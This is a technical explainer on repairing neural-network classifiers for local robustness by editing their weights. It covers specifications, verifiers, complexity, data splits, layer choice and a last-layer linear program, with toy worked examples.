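# Repairing neural networks for local robustness by editing their weights: methods, measurement and fair comparison

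## What it means to repair a classifier for local robustness

A neural-network classifier takes an input, such as an image, and assigns it one of a fixed list of labels. Training on labelled examples sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine which label it assigns. A trained classifier may label a photograph correctly but switch to a wrong label when the pixels change by amounts too small to see. The classifier is locally robust around an input if no such switch occurs within a stated neighbourhood of that input. Local robustness repair means changing some of the weights after training so that the chosen neighbourhoods contain no wrong labels, while changing the rest of the network's behaviour as little as possible.

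### The network and its parts

Most work on repair concerns feed-forward networks, in which values pass through a series of layers in one direction. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix W and adds a bias vector b. Every layer but the last then applies an activation function to each entry of the result, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The last layer produces one score per class, called a logit, and the classifier picks the class with the highest logit. The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class, so the input is classified correctly if the margin is positive.

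Repair also requires splitting the network into two parts. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats a classifier as a feature extractor followed by a smaller number of layers that classify the extracted features. If the repair changes only the last layer, the extractor stays frozen, so the features h(x) of each input x are fixed and the logits are W h(x) + b. However, the last layer has only one row of weights per class. *WARP* (2026), a repair method for language classifiers, edits the layer before it because a last layer with few classes has too few weights to meet a growing number of requirements.

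The rest of this section uses a network small enough to work through by hand. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and classifies them as A or B. Its hidden layer computes z₁ = x₁ − x₂ and z₂ = x₂ − x₁, and its features are h₁ = ReLU(z₁) and h₂ = ReLU(z₂). The logit of A is always 0.1. The logit of B is h₁ + h₂, so both weights into B equal 1. The network therefore outputs B when the two inputs differ by more than 0.1.

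### The specification

A local robustness specification for an input x with correct label y requires the classifier to assign y to every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, where ε is a chosen distance. The norm ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single coordinate, so every pixel of an image can change by up to ε at once. The set of all such x′ is called the ε-ball around x, although in this norm it is a box. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of methods for proving robustness, expresses the same requirement as an optimisation problem, in which one finds the smallest margin in the ball and checks that it is positive.

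In the toy network, the input (0.5, 0.5) has correct label A, and ε = 0.1. Both features are zero at this input, and the logits are 0.1 for A and 0 for B, so the network correctly predicts A. At (0.6, 0.4), which lies in the ball, h₁ = 0.2, the logit of B rises to 0.2, and the margin falls to −0.1, so the network predicts B. This point is a counterexample, and the specification fails even though an ordinary accuracy test would count (0.5, 0.5) as a success.

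Definitions of local robustness differ on which label the network must give throughout the ball. *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Chi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) requires the label the network gives at the centre. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) defines robustness in the same way and points out that a classifier can be confidently wrong at x and still be perfectly robust there. A repair therefore has to aim at the correct label, which somebody must supply.

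### The repair problem

Repair starts from a list of specifications, called the repair set, some of which the network violates. The task is to find a change Δ to the weights such that the edited network has a positive margin at every point of every listed ball and otherwise behaves as before. The margin requirement is exact, but "otherwise behaves as before" needs a definition, and researchers have proposed several.

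One way to limit the damage from a repair is to keep the weight change Δ small. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), which applies the same techniques to fairness, minimises the sum of the absolute changes to the last layer's weights and biases. Another way is to limit the damage directly, as in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026), which accepts a repaired network only if its accuracy on clean data has dropped by no more than a set tolerance. According to *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021), a good repair should correct the network's behaviour on the given inputs and similar ones, leave its behaviour on dissimilar inputs unchanged, and be quick.

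The size of a weight change is only a proxy for how much a network's behaviour changes, and sometimes a poor one. Sotoudeh and Thakur's tool, PRDNN, finds the provably smallest single-layer change under its chosen measure of size. When Chi and colleagues used it to correct 50 adversarial inputs (inputs altered to cause an error) on a small network for handwritten digits, accuracy on unaltered test digits fell by 30.9 percentage points. This was the best result they got after trying every eligible layer.

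Repair differs in aim from adversarial training, the standard way of making classifiers harder to fool. Repair starts from a finished network and a short list of failures, while adversarial training works over a whole training set and may change every weight. Brau and colleagues describe adversarial training as adjusting the model's parameters to minimise the worst loss that an attack can reach in a ball around each training sample. The search for that worst loss is only approximate, so the resulting network has no robustness guarantee, and its robustness has to be measured against known attacks.

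Repairing a trained network has practical advantages over retraining it. Sotoudeh and Thakur give the example of SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 parameters, which takes days or weeks to retrain. The original training data may be private or lost, and retraining can introduce new errors. Fine-tuning, or continuing gradient descent on a small set of newly found failures, is faster but risks making the network misclassify inputs it previously got right. The distinction between repair and these methods is partly a matter of convention. *PRUNE* (2025) counts both retraining and fine-tuning as repair methods, alongside direct changes to parameters and added patch networks.

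Adversarial training does not always lose to repair when data are scarce. Chi and colleagues included TRADES, a well-known adversarial training method, in their comparison. On a convolutional digit classifier with ε = 0.05, between 84% and 100% of the balls withstood a strong battery of attacks after TRADES, and clean accuracy fell by less than one point. On the small fully connected network at the same ε, clean accuracy fell by about 87 points with 100 or more adversarial samples. At ε = 0.3, the convolutional network had no defence left. The case for repair therefore rests less on adversarial training being weak than on its lack of guarantees, since users cannot choose which specifications must hold and then obtain a proof that they do.

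### One point or a whole region

A repair is point-wise if it must correct a finite list of inputs, and region-wise if at least one specification covers infinitely many inputs, as every ε-ball with ε > 0 does. The distinction is easy to overlook in practice because the evidence of a robustness failure is usually a single input found by an attack.

In the toy network, an edit can correct a counterexample without making the whole ball robust. Suppose the repairer may change only the two weights into B and wants to correct the counterexample (0.6, 0.4). Lowering the weight on h₁ from 1 to 0.4 reduces the logit of B there to 0.08 and makes the margin 0.02. This edit corrects every point of the ball with x₁ > x₂. But at (0.4, 0.6) the active feature is h₂, whose weight has not changed, so the margin is still −0.1.

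Ma and colleagues rely on the fact that a network's output varies continuously with its input, so correcting one point also corrects some neighbourhood of it. That neighbourhood is not guaranteed to fill the ball, and with hundreds of input dimensions it can fall short in many directions.

Chi and colleagues measured how far correcting individual adversarial inputs falls short of local robustness. On the small digit network, with 50 adversarial inputs and ε = 0.05, PRDNN and a later provable tool called APRNN both corrected all 50. They then drew ten other adversarial inputs from each of the same balls, and the networks edited by PRDNN and APRNN classified 44% and 47% of these correctly, respectively. A fresh attack on the edited networks found a new counterexample in all 50 balls after PRDNN's repair and in 49 after APRNN's. On two larger networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs,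 the attack succeeded in every ball after either tool's repair. Both tools did what the experiment required, which was to correct the given points, but correcting a counterexample does not establish that the input is now robust.

Many methods respond by adding the new counterexamples to the list and repairing again, but this loop needs a stopping criterion. However many points the network labels correctly, the ball contains infinitely many others, and an attack that finds no counterexamples may have missed some.

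### What a verifier does

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a specification for the whole ball. Given enough time, a complete verifier always determines whether the specification holds or a counterexample exists. An incomplete verifier may also return "unknown". A sound verifier, whether complete or incomplete, never certifies a ball that contains a counterexample. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest round of a contest that runs verifiers on common file formats and hardware.

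Most incomplete verifiers, and many complete ones, use bound propagation. They compute limits on each layer's values that hold for every input in the ball, then use those limits to compute the next layer's. The simplest version uses intervals. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the rule in terms of an interval's centre μ and radius r. A layer with weights W and biases b turns the centre into Wμ + b and the radius into |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of W's entries. The verifier then applies the ReLU to both ends of the interval.

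The first hidden neuron of the toy network computes z₁ = x₁ − x₂, where each input has centre 0.5 and radius 0.1. So z₁ has centre 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and radius 1 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.2. It therefore lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and after the ReLU h₁ lies between 0 and 0.2. Verification researchers call such a neuron unstable, because the input to its ReLU may fall on either side of zero. The second neuron gives the same interval for h₂.

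With the original weights, the logit of B therefore lies between 0 and 0.4, and the margin is at least 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3. This bound is valid but too pessimistic. The real minimum is −0.1, because z₂ = −z₁ means the two features can never be positive together, so h₁ + h₂ never exceeds 0.2. Interval arithmetic ignores such dependencies, as *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) explains, and the excess grows as loose bounds pass through further layers. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes the method as the fastest and loosest of the main ones, with bounds that often become too wide to be useful on deep networks.

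Tighter verifiers keep part of the relation between a neuron's input and its output. If z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then ReLU(z) is never more than u(z − l)/(u − l), the straight line joining the two ends of its graph, and never less than kz for any fixed k between 0 and 1. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes one rule for choosing the lower line, which sets k = 1 if u ≥ |l| and k = 0 otherwise. In the toy network, the upper lines are h₁ ≤ 0.5z₁ + 0.1 and h₂ ≤ 0.5z₂ + 0.1. Adding them cancels z₁ and z₂ and gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 0.2. This bound is exact here, but in larger networks linear bounds are usually loose too.

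The difference affects the repair itself. Take the input (0.7, 0.3), which lies outside the ball and whose correct label is B.

| Weights into B | True smallest margin in the ball | Interval bound | Linear bound | Label at (0.7, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 (original) | −0.10 | −0.30 | −0.10 | B |
| 0.4 and 1 (one point fixed) | −0.10 | −0.18 | −0.10 | B |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.02 | −0.06 | 0.02 | B |
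| 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.06 | A (wrong) |

Setting both weights to 0.4 repairs the ball and keeps the outside input correctly classified, but a verifier that uses only intervals cannot prove the repair. Getting a proof from that verifier requires reducing the weights further. At 0.2 it can prove the repair, but the network then misclassifies the outside input. A loose verifier can therefore make a repair less accurate as well as slower.

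Complete verifiers remedy this looseness by splitting the problem. If the ball is cut into four equal squares, interval bounds prove the 0.4 edit on each of them. This takes little computation with two inputs, but an image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784, and halving the range of each would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ pieces, so practical tools have to choose carefully what to split. Li and colleagues report that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete and that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the radius that a complete one would. Some looseness therefore seems unavoidable. According to Ma and colleagues, solver-based complete verifiers are practical for networks with hundreds of neurons, and incomplete verifiers for networks with up to around 100,000.

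### How hard repair is

Repairing a network means finding weights for which verification would succeed. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) places this problem in standard complexity classes. The formal problem is to decide whether changing at most k weights can make every input in a given region produce an output in a given target region. When k = 0, no weights change and the problem is verification, so repair is at least as hard as verification.

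Wurm shows that the problem lies in Σ₂ᵖ if the edited weights must come from a finite grid of values. This class contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works against every reply?", where both the choice and the replies have short descriptions. In repair, the choice is the new weights and the reply is a possible counterexample. If the weights may be any real numbers, the problem lies in ∃∀ℝ, which contains questions of the same form whose conditions are polynomial equations and inequalities over the real numbers.

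The toy network shows why the class changes. The logit of B is w₁h₁ + w₂h₂. When the weights are known constants, every condition is linear within each on-or-off pattern of the ReLUs, and existing verifiers depend on that. When the weights are also unknown, the logit contains products of unknowns. Wurm shows the effect on a related problem. Deciding whether small errors in a network's stored weights could make it produce a bad output is already complete for ∃ℝ, the class with a single "there is" over the reals, even when the network has no ReLUs and ordinary verification is easy.

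Both results on repair are upper bounds, meaning that repair is no harder than the hardest problems in those classes. In both cases, Wurm only conjectures completeness, which would mean that repair is also as hard as those problems. In practice, a tool that solves for real-valued weights and then rounds them has switched from one problem to the other, and a proof for the unrounded weights does not automatically carry over to the rounded ones.

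A problem that is hard in the worst case can still have easy special cases, and much of the field works on one of them. Sotoudeh and Thakur note that repairing a single layer is NP-hard in general, but that if the last layer is linear and the repair set is a finite list of points, the task becomes a linear program, solvable in polynomial time. The features of each point are then known numbers, so no unknown multiplies another. If the repair set contains balls instead of points, the features vary, and the problem again involves products of unknowns.

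Existing methods fall into three families according to how they compute the weight changes. Constraint solving turns the specifications into inequalities on the weight changes and passes them to a solver. Gradient editing takes repeated steps to lower a loss that measures how far the network is from meeting the specifications, often with a verifier to determine when to stop. Search editing picks a few weights that seem responsible for the failures and tries new values for them without using gradients.

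## Writing the specification, finding violations and dividing the data

Repair methods do not check the specifications they are given, so these need to be checked before any weights are changed. If the list contains a wrong label, or two specifications that no network can satisfy together, the method either fails or damages the network.

### Norm, radius and free pixels

The writer of a specification chooses a norm, a radius and the coordinates that may vary. Most people choose the maximum norm, partly because bound propagation works directly on its box-shaped balls. Ma and colleagues' method accepts only boxes. When a proof fails, it halves the box along one coordinate, and they note that this splitting does not carry over directly to Euclidean balls. The values that the norm measures also matter. *WARP* certifies a Euclidean radius around the features that enter the edited layer, and that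 radius does not translate into a set of permitted changes to the text.

The meaning of a radius depends on the pixel scale. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a radius of 8/255 allows each pixel to change by up to eight grey levels. If the network divides pixel values by 0.25 before its first layer, the same radius becomes 32/255 after scaling. The box of allowed inputs should also be clipped to the pixel range. With ε = 0.1, the interval around a black pixel, which has value 0, runs from −0.1 to 0.1. The negative half corresponds to no image, so proving anything about it is wasted effort.

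In an application, the radius should reflect the sensor noise or tampering that the classifier has to withstand, since no formula gives the right value. Chi and colleagues use 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, and 4/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the radius has to be below 0.5, because every ball of radius 0.5 contains the uniform mid-grey image, and two balls with different labels cannot both be robust if they share an image.

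The number of free pixels changes the task at least as much as the radius does. In the adversarial repair tasks of Ma and colleagues, only the first k non-zero pixels of an image may vary, by up to 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10. With k = 16, the box has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 corners, and a tool can include constraints for each one. APRNN works this way and took over 12,000 seconds on average. If all 784 pixels of a digit may vary, the box has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, and a method must rely on bounds instead. Ma and colleagues also tried this and succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts, but with a radius of only 0.001.

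A rough calculation shows how much these tasks differ. If a logit were a weighted sum of the pixels, a perturbation could change it by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights on the free pixels. If those weights were equal in size, the limit would be proportional to ε times the number of free pixels. That product is 1.6 for 16 pixels at radius 0.1, about 0.8 for 784 pixels at 0.001, and 39.2 for 784 pixels at 0.05, the smallest MNIST radius in the experiments of Chi and colleagues. Although real networks are not linear and pixels differ in importance, success on 16 pixels, or on a whole image at a tiny radius, is weak evidence that a method will succeed on whole-image balls at the usual radii.

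### Inputs that are already misclassified

If the network misclassifies the centre of a ball, it violates the specification without any attack. Chi and colleagues start from images that an attack has altered, and leave out errors with other causes, such as biased training data or overfitting. They require the label that the network gives the centre to hold throughout the ball, so if the centre were misclassified, they would be requiring the wrong label. Ma and colleagues instead draw the centres of their balls from misclassified training images and require the true label.

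Both choices are legitimate, but the repair tasks differ. A repair that starts from a misclassified centre has to correct an ordinary error and make the correction robust, and it may also raise clean accuracy. It is best to separate the two kinds of ball and report efficacy for each. Someone should also check the label of every misclassified centre, because labelling mistakes are probably over-represented among a good network's errors, and a repair would extend such a mistake to a whole ball.

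### When the specification is wrong

Two specifications contradict each other if their balls share a point and their labels differ. Under the maximum norm, two balls of radius ε overlap exactly when no coordinate of their centres differs by more than 2ε. In the toy network, (0.5, 0.5) has label A and (0.7, 0.3) has label B. Each coordinate differs by 0.2, so at ε = 0.1 both balls contain (0.6, 0.4), and no network can satisfy both specifications. At ε = 0.09 the balls do not overlap, and setting both weights into B to 0.5 satisfies both specifications. The logit of B is then at most 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09 in the first ball and at least 0.5 × 0.22 = 0.11 in the second, while the logit of A is 0.1 throughout.

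Finding these contradictions takes one comparison for each pair of centres with different labels, or at most 499,500 comparisons for 1,000 balls. The check should also cover the preservation set, because an input there that lies inside a ball with a different label causes the same problem.

Balls that do not overlap can still conflict once some layers are frozen. The toy network's features depend only on the difference between x₁ and x₂, so (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.9) both have features (0, 0). If the second input had label B, no change to the last layer could separate them, although a change to the first layer could. Chi and colleagues discuss a related case where the boxes around the sampled features of two differently labelled balls overlap. Their repair can handle this because it adds a separate patch network for each ball, which a method that edits one shared set of weights cannot do.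 Overlapping boxes do not prove a contradiction, though, because the network may never produce features in the overlap.

A consistent specification can still require the wrong answer when the ball contains images that a person would label differently from its centre. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, measured how often this happens. They collected counterexamples found by αβ-CROWN, a leading verifier, and asked whether a person would accept the network's label for each. In one case, the original image was a 0, but the counterexample looked like a 6 and the network labelled it a 6.

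As a stand-in for a person, the researchers used nine other classifiers for MNIST and 13 for CIFAR-10, and accepted any label that about 30% of them gave. On one MNIST network at ε = 0.03, these classifiers accepted the network's label for 48 of 695 counterexamples (6.9%), and on one CIFAR-10 network for 12 of 615 (2%). The researchers then checked the counterexamples by hand, and their corrections bring the totals to 79 (11%) and 35 (6%), although the paper gives a slightly higher 12.86% for MNIST. A counterexample whose label is acceptable is only a false alarm in verification, but it does harm in repair because the method changes weights to make the network call a recognisable 6 a 0.

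Afzal and colleagues propose permitting, throughout the ball, any label that the other classifiers give to its centre. On the same MNIST network, this reduced the questionable counterexamples to 22 of 682, and αβ-CROWN proved 307 balls instead of 294. However, the relaxed specification is awkward for repair. The ordinary specification is a list of inequalities that must all hold, one for each wrong class, whereas the relaxed one requires at least one permitted logit to exceed every forbidden one, an either/or condition that a linear program cannot express directly. It is often simpler to shrink the radius or drop the ball and record the change.

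### Sorting the candidates

The next step is to find out which of the remaining specifications the network already meets. An attack comes first because it takes little compute. If it finds a point in the ball that the network labels wrongly, the specification is violated. A verifier then tries to prove the others, and any specification that neither tool proves or refutes is undecided. A failed proof from an incomplete verifier does not count as a violation, since the ball may still be robust, as the toy network's ball was after the 0.4 edit.

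*Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) runs several verifiers, from fastest to slowest, since a proof from any sound verifier is enough. On one MNIST network, a fast verifier based on linear programming certified 14% of inputs, and a slower one based on semidefinite programming certified 22%. Using the slow verifier only on inputs the fast one had not certified took 72 minutes instead of 156. It also raised the certified share to 36%, because the slow verifier had failed to converge on some inputs. Attacks gave an upper limit of 48%, since an input that an attack breaks cannot be robust. The true share of robust inputs was therefore between 36% and 48%, with 12% of inputs undecided.

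The radius strongly affects how the candidates divide. The counts below come from αβ-CROWN runs by Afzal and colleagues on three MNIST networks.

| Network | ε | Violated | Proved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 0.03 | 695 | 294 | 4 |
| 2 layers | 0.05 | 881 | 96 | 16 |
| 4 layers | 0.03 | 340 | 518 | 68 |
| 4 layers | 0.05 | 584 | 160 | 182 |
| 6 layers | 0.03 | 313 | 402 | 125 |
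| 6 layers | 0.05 | 507 | 102 | 231 |

Raising ε from 0.03 to 0.05 reduced the number of proofs by at least two thirds on every network. On the six-layer network, it also left more than a quarter of the balls undecided.

The repair set should include violated balls but not proved ones, which inflate efficacy. If all 926 balls of the four-layer network at ε = 0.03 went into the repair set, the unedited network would already score 56%. But an edit can introduce violations in proved balls, so their centres can go into the preservation set, and the balls themselves need verifying again after the repair.

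If the user needs a proof for every ball on the list, the undecided balls belong in the repair set, even though some may need no repair and the verifier may time out on them again after the edit. Otherwise it is better to keep them as a separate group and report how many balls are violated, proved and undecided before and after the edit.

### Dividing the data

A repair needs data for five purposes, and an overlap between two of them usually makes the result look better than it is.

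| Set | Use | Overlap to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | Supplies the specifications from which the method computes the edit | With the generalisation set: corrections that apply only to the listed balls would pass for generalisation |
| Preservation | Supplies correct labels that the edit has to keep | With the test set: drawdown would look too small, because the method was protecting the inputs that measure it |
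| Validation | Guides the choice of layer, step size and stopping point | With the test or generalisation set: the reported score would be the best of several attempts |
| Generalisation | Shows whether the repair carries over to new balls of the same kind | With the repair or validation set |
| Test | Measures clean accuracy, once all choices are final | With any other set |

Researchers should split the data by original image, so that all altered copies of an image fall in the same set. Ma and colleagues come close to this in their point-wise experiments on corrupted digits. For each type of corruption, they have 10,000 altered MNIST test images. They draw 100 inputs to repair from a pool of 1,000 and use the other 9,000 as the generalisation set. They measure clean accuracy on the unaltered test images, which include the originals of the 100 repaired inputs, but these can change the result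 by at most one percentage point.

With ε-balls, a test of the repair is easily mistaken for a test of generalisation. A new attack inside a repaired ball tests only whether that ball is repaired. Testing generalisation requires balls around new images, sorted like the repair set by whether the original network already met the specification on them. If it did so on half of them, a score of 50% after the repair would show no gain.

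Training that prepares a network for repair needs its own data. *WARP* may first fine-tune the layer it will edit together with the final layer, using an auxiliary set that shares no inputs with the other sets. However, it chooses its evaluation inputs after this step, so that the fine-tuned network starts with 0% accuracy on the repair set and 100% on the inputs used to measure damage. The results therefore leave out any accuracy lost in fine-tuning. A fair comparison uses the network before any change as its reference point.

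### Choosing the layers to edit

If the earlier layers are frozen, a program can compute each input's features once and reuse them. Bounds on the features over a ball also stay valid when the later weights change, so a verifier has to repeat its analysis only for the later layers after each edit. The disadvantage is that no edit to the later layers can give different labels to inputs with the same features.

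Freezing also leaves fewer weights to edit. One of the MNIST networks that Ma and colleagues repair has three 100-neuron hidden layers. Its last layer has 1,010 weights and biases, the layer before it has 10,100, and the first has 78,500. Each input to be corrected adds nine inequalities, one for each wrong digit, so 1,000 inputs would put 9,000 inequalities on the 1,010 weights and biases in the last layer. In a text classifier with two classes and 768 features, the last layer has 1,536 weights, while a square layer before it, the kind *WARP* edits, has 589,824.

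Many tools leave the choice of layer to the user. Sotoudeh and Thakur's PRDNN takes the layer number as an input, and if its linear program has no solution, no edit to that layer alone will work. Chi and colleagues call the choice an open challenge. They work on the second-to-last fully connected layer because of the common view that late layers determine the network's decision.

Ma and colleagues argue for editing the feature extractor instead, because a large change to the late layers alters which features lead to which label for every input. Their example is a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted during training that makes the network give the attacker's label. APRNN's edit to the late layers lowered accuracy by nearly 40 points, while their edit to the feature extractor lowered it by 1.5. However, APRNN computes its edit by linear programming and their tool uses gradient descent, so the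 choice of layer may not explain the whole gap.

Changing a single layer can have a large effect. In *DeepProv*, Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues (2025) altered the activations of one layer without changing the weights, and improved accuracy under attack by about 55% on average. This result doesn't settle which layer to choose, and two papers from 2026 cast doubt on the habit of choosing a late one.

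*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) compared always editing the final layer with an adaptive method that edits whichever layer a gradient-based score selects. Given one clean example on CIFAR-10, the adaptive method cut a backdoor's success rate to 1.3%, against 2.6% for final-layer editing, and clean accuracy was 0.7 points higher. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, the backdoor's success rate was again roughly half that of final-layer editing, but accuracy was 1.1 points lower. The adaptive method selects a layer again in each round and may edit several, so the comparison does not isolate the choice of layer. The experiments also covered only backdoors and misleading cues in the training data and did not use ε-balls.

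*Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (Pasichnyk, 2026) tested layer choice exhaustively on one network, a ResNet-18 that made 453 errors on 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The network has seven groups of layers, and Pasichnyk retrained each of the 35 possible sets of three from the same starting point. The results ranged from 18 fewer errors to 20 more. The set chosen by gradient size on misclassified images ranked 11th, no better than chance. The three worst sets all included the last convolutional block, and the two worst also included the final layer. But the second-best set also included the last convolutional block, so editing late layers is not harmful in itself.

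These were ordinary errors, and the whole range amounts to about 0.4 points of accuracy. Some of that range is noise, since one set that removed 22 errors in an earlier run removed only 9 in this one. The results are also a reason to choose the layer using validation data. The average set removed about two errors, but anyone who tried all 35 sets on the test images and reported only the best result would have reported removing 18.

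Neither paper gives a rule for choosing which layer to edit for ε-balls. A reasonable approach is to try the last layer first, because editing it takes little compute, and then compare it on validation balls with the layer before it and at least one earlier layer.

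## Solving for new last-layer weights

Correcting a finite list of points by changing the last layer's weights is a linear program. Correcting whole ε-balls reintroduces products of unknowns, because the features vary within each ball and are multiplied by the unknown weights. One remedy is to enclose all the features of a ball in a box. The worst point of a box has a simple formula, which makes the repair a linear program again.

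### One inequality for a whole ball

Bound propagation through the frozen layers gives a lower and an upper bound on each feature over the ball. Let c be the vector of midpoints of these ranges and r the vector of half-widths, so that feature h_j lies between c_j − r_j and c_j + r_j. For the correct class and one rival class, let d be the difference between their weight vectors and b the difference between their biases, both taken as correct minus rival. At features h, the correct class's score minus the rival's is d·h + b.

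Feature j contributes d_j h_j to this lead. If d_j is positive, the contribution is smallest at the lower end of the range, and if d_j is negative, it is smallest at the upper end. In both cases the smallest value is d_j c_j − r_j|d_j|. The features of a box vary independently, so all these worst cases occur together at one corner, and the smallest lead anywhere in the box is

d·c + b − r·|d|,

where |d| contains the absolute values of d's entries. The specification holds if this expression is positive for every rival class. Its last term lowers the lead in proportion to how far each feature can move, so keeping the expression positive tends to shift weight from features that vary widely over the ball to features that stay steady.

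### The linear program

The unknowns are the new weights and biases. Everything in the expression is linear in them except |d|, and a standard device removes that obstacle. For each entry, the program adds a variable t_j with t_j ≥ d_j and t_j ≥ −d_j, and uses r·t in place of r·|d|. A solver may pick a t_j larger than |d_j|, but this only makes the requirement stricter, so every solution is still valid. No solution is lost either, because t_j = |d_j| is always allowed. The same device turns the sum of absolute weight changes into a linear objective. The program is then:

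- Minimise the sum of the absolute changes to the last layer's weights and biases.
- For every ball in the repair set and every rival class, require d·c + b − r·t ≥ γ, where γ is a chosen positive margin.
- For every input in the preservation set and every rival class, require d·h + b ≥ γ, where h is the input's feature vector. This is the same inequality for a box of zero width.

For the MNIST network described earlier, the program has 4,500 variables t, one for each of 100 features in each of 45 pairs of classes, in addition to the last layer's weights and biases. This number does not grow with the repair set. Commercial solvers routinely handle programs of this size.

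*Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* (Goldberger, Adi and colleagues, 2020) defined the older, point-wise version of the task, which is to find the network closest to the original that gives the required labels on a fixed list of inputs. It measured closeness by the sum of the absolute weight changes (the L1 norm) or by the largest single change (the L∞ norm). It restricted the edit to one layer because changing several layers at once multiplies unknown weights together. For example, in a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons, two outputs and all eight weights free, each output is a sum of products of unknowns, with a ReLU inside each product. If only one layer changes, no unknowns are multiplied together, and if that layer is the last, no unknown passes through a ReLU.

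### A worked example

For example, a classifier with two classes and two features might have d = (1, −1) and b = 0. If bound propagation encloses the features of a ball in the box [1.0, 1.4] × [0.6, 1.2], the box has centre c = (1.2, 0.9) and half-widths r = (0.2, 0.3). The margin at the centre is 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3. The worst margin is 0.3 − (0.2 + 0.3) = −0.2, at the corner (1.0, 1.2), so the repair has to raise this margin by at least 0.2.

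The two weight vectors have to be subtracted before the margin is bounded. Suppose the correct class has weights (2, 1) and its rival (1, 2), which gives the same d. Over the box, the correct logit is at least 2.6 and the rival's is at most 3.8. Subtracting these limits gives a worst margin of −1.2 instead of −0.2, because the two limits occur at different values of the same features.

Adding one unit to d₁ or b raises the margin at the worst corner by 1, and adding one unit to d₂ raises it by 1.2. The smallest edit in the L1 norm changes only d₂, by 0.2/1.2 = 1/6. The smallest edit in the L∞ norm raises all three numbers by 1/16. Minimizing the L1 norm generally changes a few weights by larger amounts, while minimizing the L∞ norm changes many by a little.

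A clean input of the other class might have features (0.9, 1.0). Before the edit, d·h + b is −0.1 for this input, and the negative sign means the network correctly chooses the other class. Raising d₂ by 1/6 changes the value to 0.9 − 0.833 = 0.067, so the network misclassifies the input. The L∞ edit also makes the network misclassify it.

Adding the clean input to the preservation set makes the required edit much larger. The value must be at least zero at (1.0, 1.2) and at most zero at (0.9, 1.0). Subtracting one condition from the other gives 0.1d₁ + 0.2d₂ ≥ 0. With d₁ = 1, d₂ must rise to −0.5. This makes the value 0.4 at both points, so b must fall to −0.4 to return both to the boundary. The total change is 0.9, more than five times the first edit, and no smaller change satisfies both conditions.

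| Requirement | d | b | Total change | Worst margin in the box | Value at (0.9, 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| Ball only | (1, −0.833) | 0 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.07 (wrong) |
| Ball and clean input, γ = 0 | (1, −0.5) | −0.4 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Ball and clean input, γ = 0.01 | (1, −0.4) | −0.51 | 1.11 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Ball and clean input, γ = 0.05 | (1, 0) | −0.95 | 1.95 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

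An edit with γ = 0 leaves ties, which even the smallest rounding error can break. Solvers also satisfy their constraints only up to a small tolerance, so γ has to exceed that tolerance and the network's rounding errors. In the example, each 0.01 of margin adds 0.21 to the total change. At γ = 0.05, the edited layer does not use the second feature, which varies more over the ball.

A margin is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the weights, because doubling every weight and bias in the last layer doubles all margins without changing any label. *WARP* applies a similar program, with a quadratic objective, to the layer before the last. It requires a margin of 1.0 on inputs to be repaired and 0.3 on inputs to be preserved, values that would not suit a network whose logits are ten times smaller.

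The preservation set matters at least as much as the margin. Without preservation constraints, the program always has a solution when every ball in the repair set has the same label, because a large enough bias makes the network give that label to every input. In an ablation, *WARP* lost nearly all its accuracy on ordinary inputs without the preservation set.

### When the program has no solution

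Suppose another clean input of the other class has features (1.1, 1.15). The original network classifies it correctly, with a value of −0.05, but the point lies inside the box. The program would have to make the value at least γ throughout the box and at most −γ at this point, so no weights satisfy both constraints and a solver reports the program as infeasible. With γ = 0, the solver would instead return d = (0, 0) and b = 0, which ties the two classes on every input. This is another reason to require a positive margin.

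If the program is infeasible, no last-layer weights work for the whole box, but some may still work for the ball, because the features that inputs in the ball produce usually fill only part of the box. Suppose the two features rise together along the line from (1.0, 0.6) to (1.4, 1.2). This line has the same box, so the program still has no solution, even though the original margin on the line is never below 0.2 and the ball needs no repair.

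The same can happen when the ball does contain counterexamples. If the features run along the other diagonal, from (1.0, 1.2) to (1.4, 0.6), the original network fails at one end. The weights d = (−1.5, −1) with b = 2.75 give a margin of 0.05 along the whole diagonal and a value of −0.05 at the clean input. This repair reverses the effect of the first feature, though, and could do a lot of damage elsewhere.

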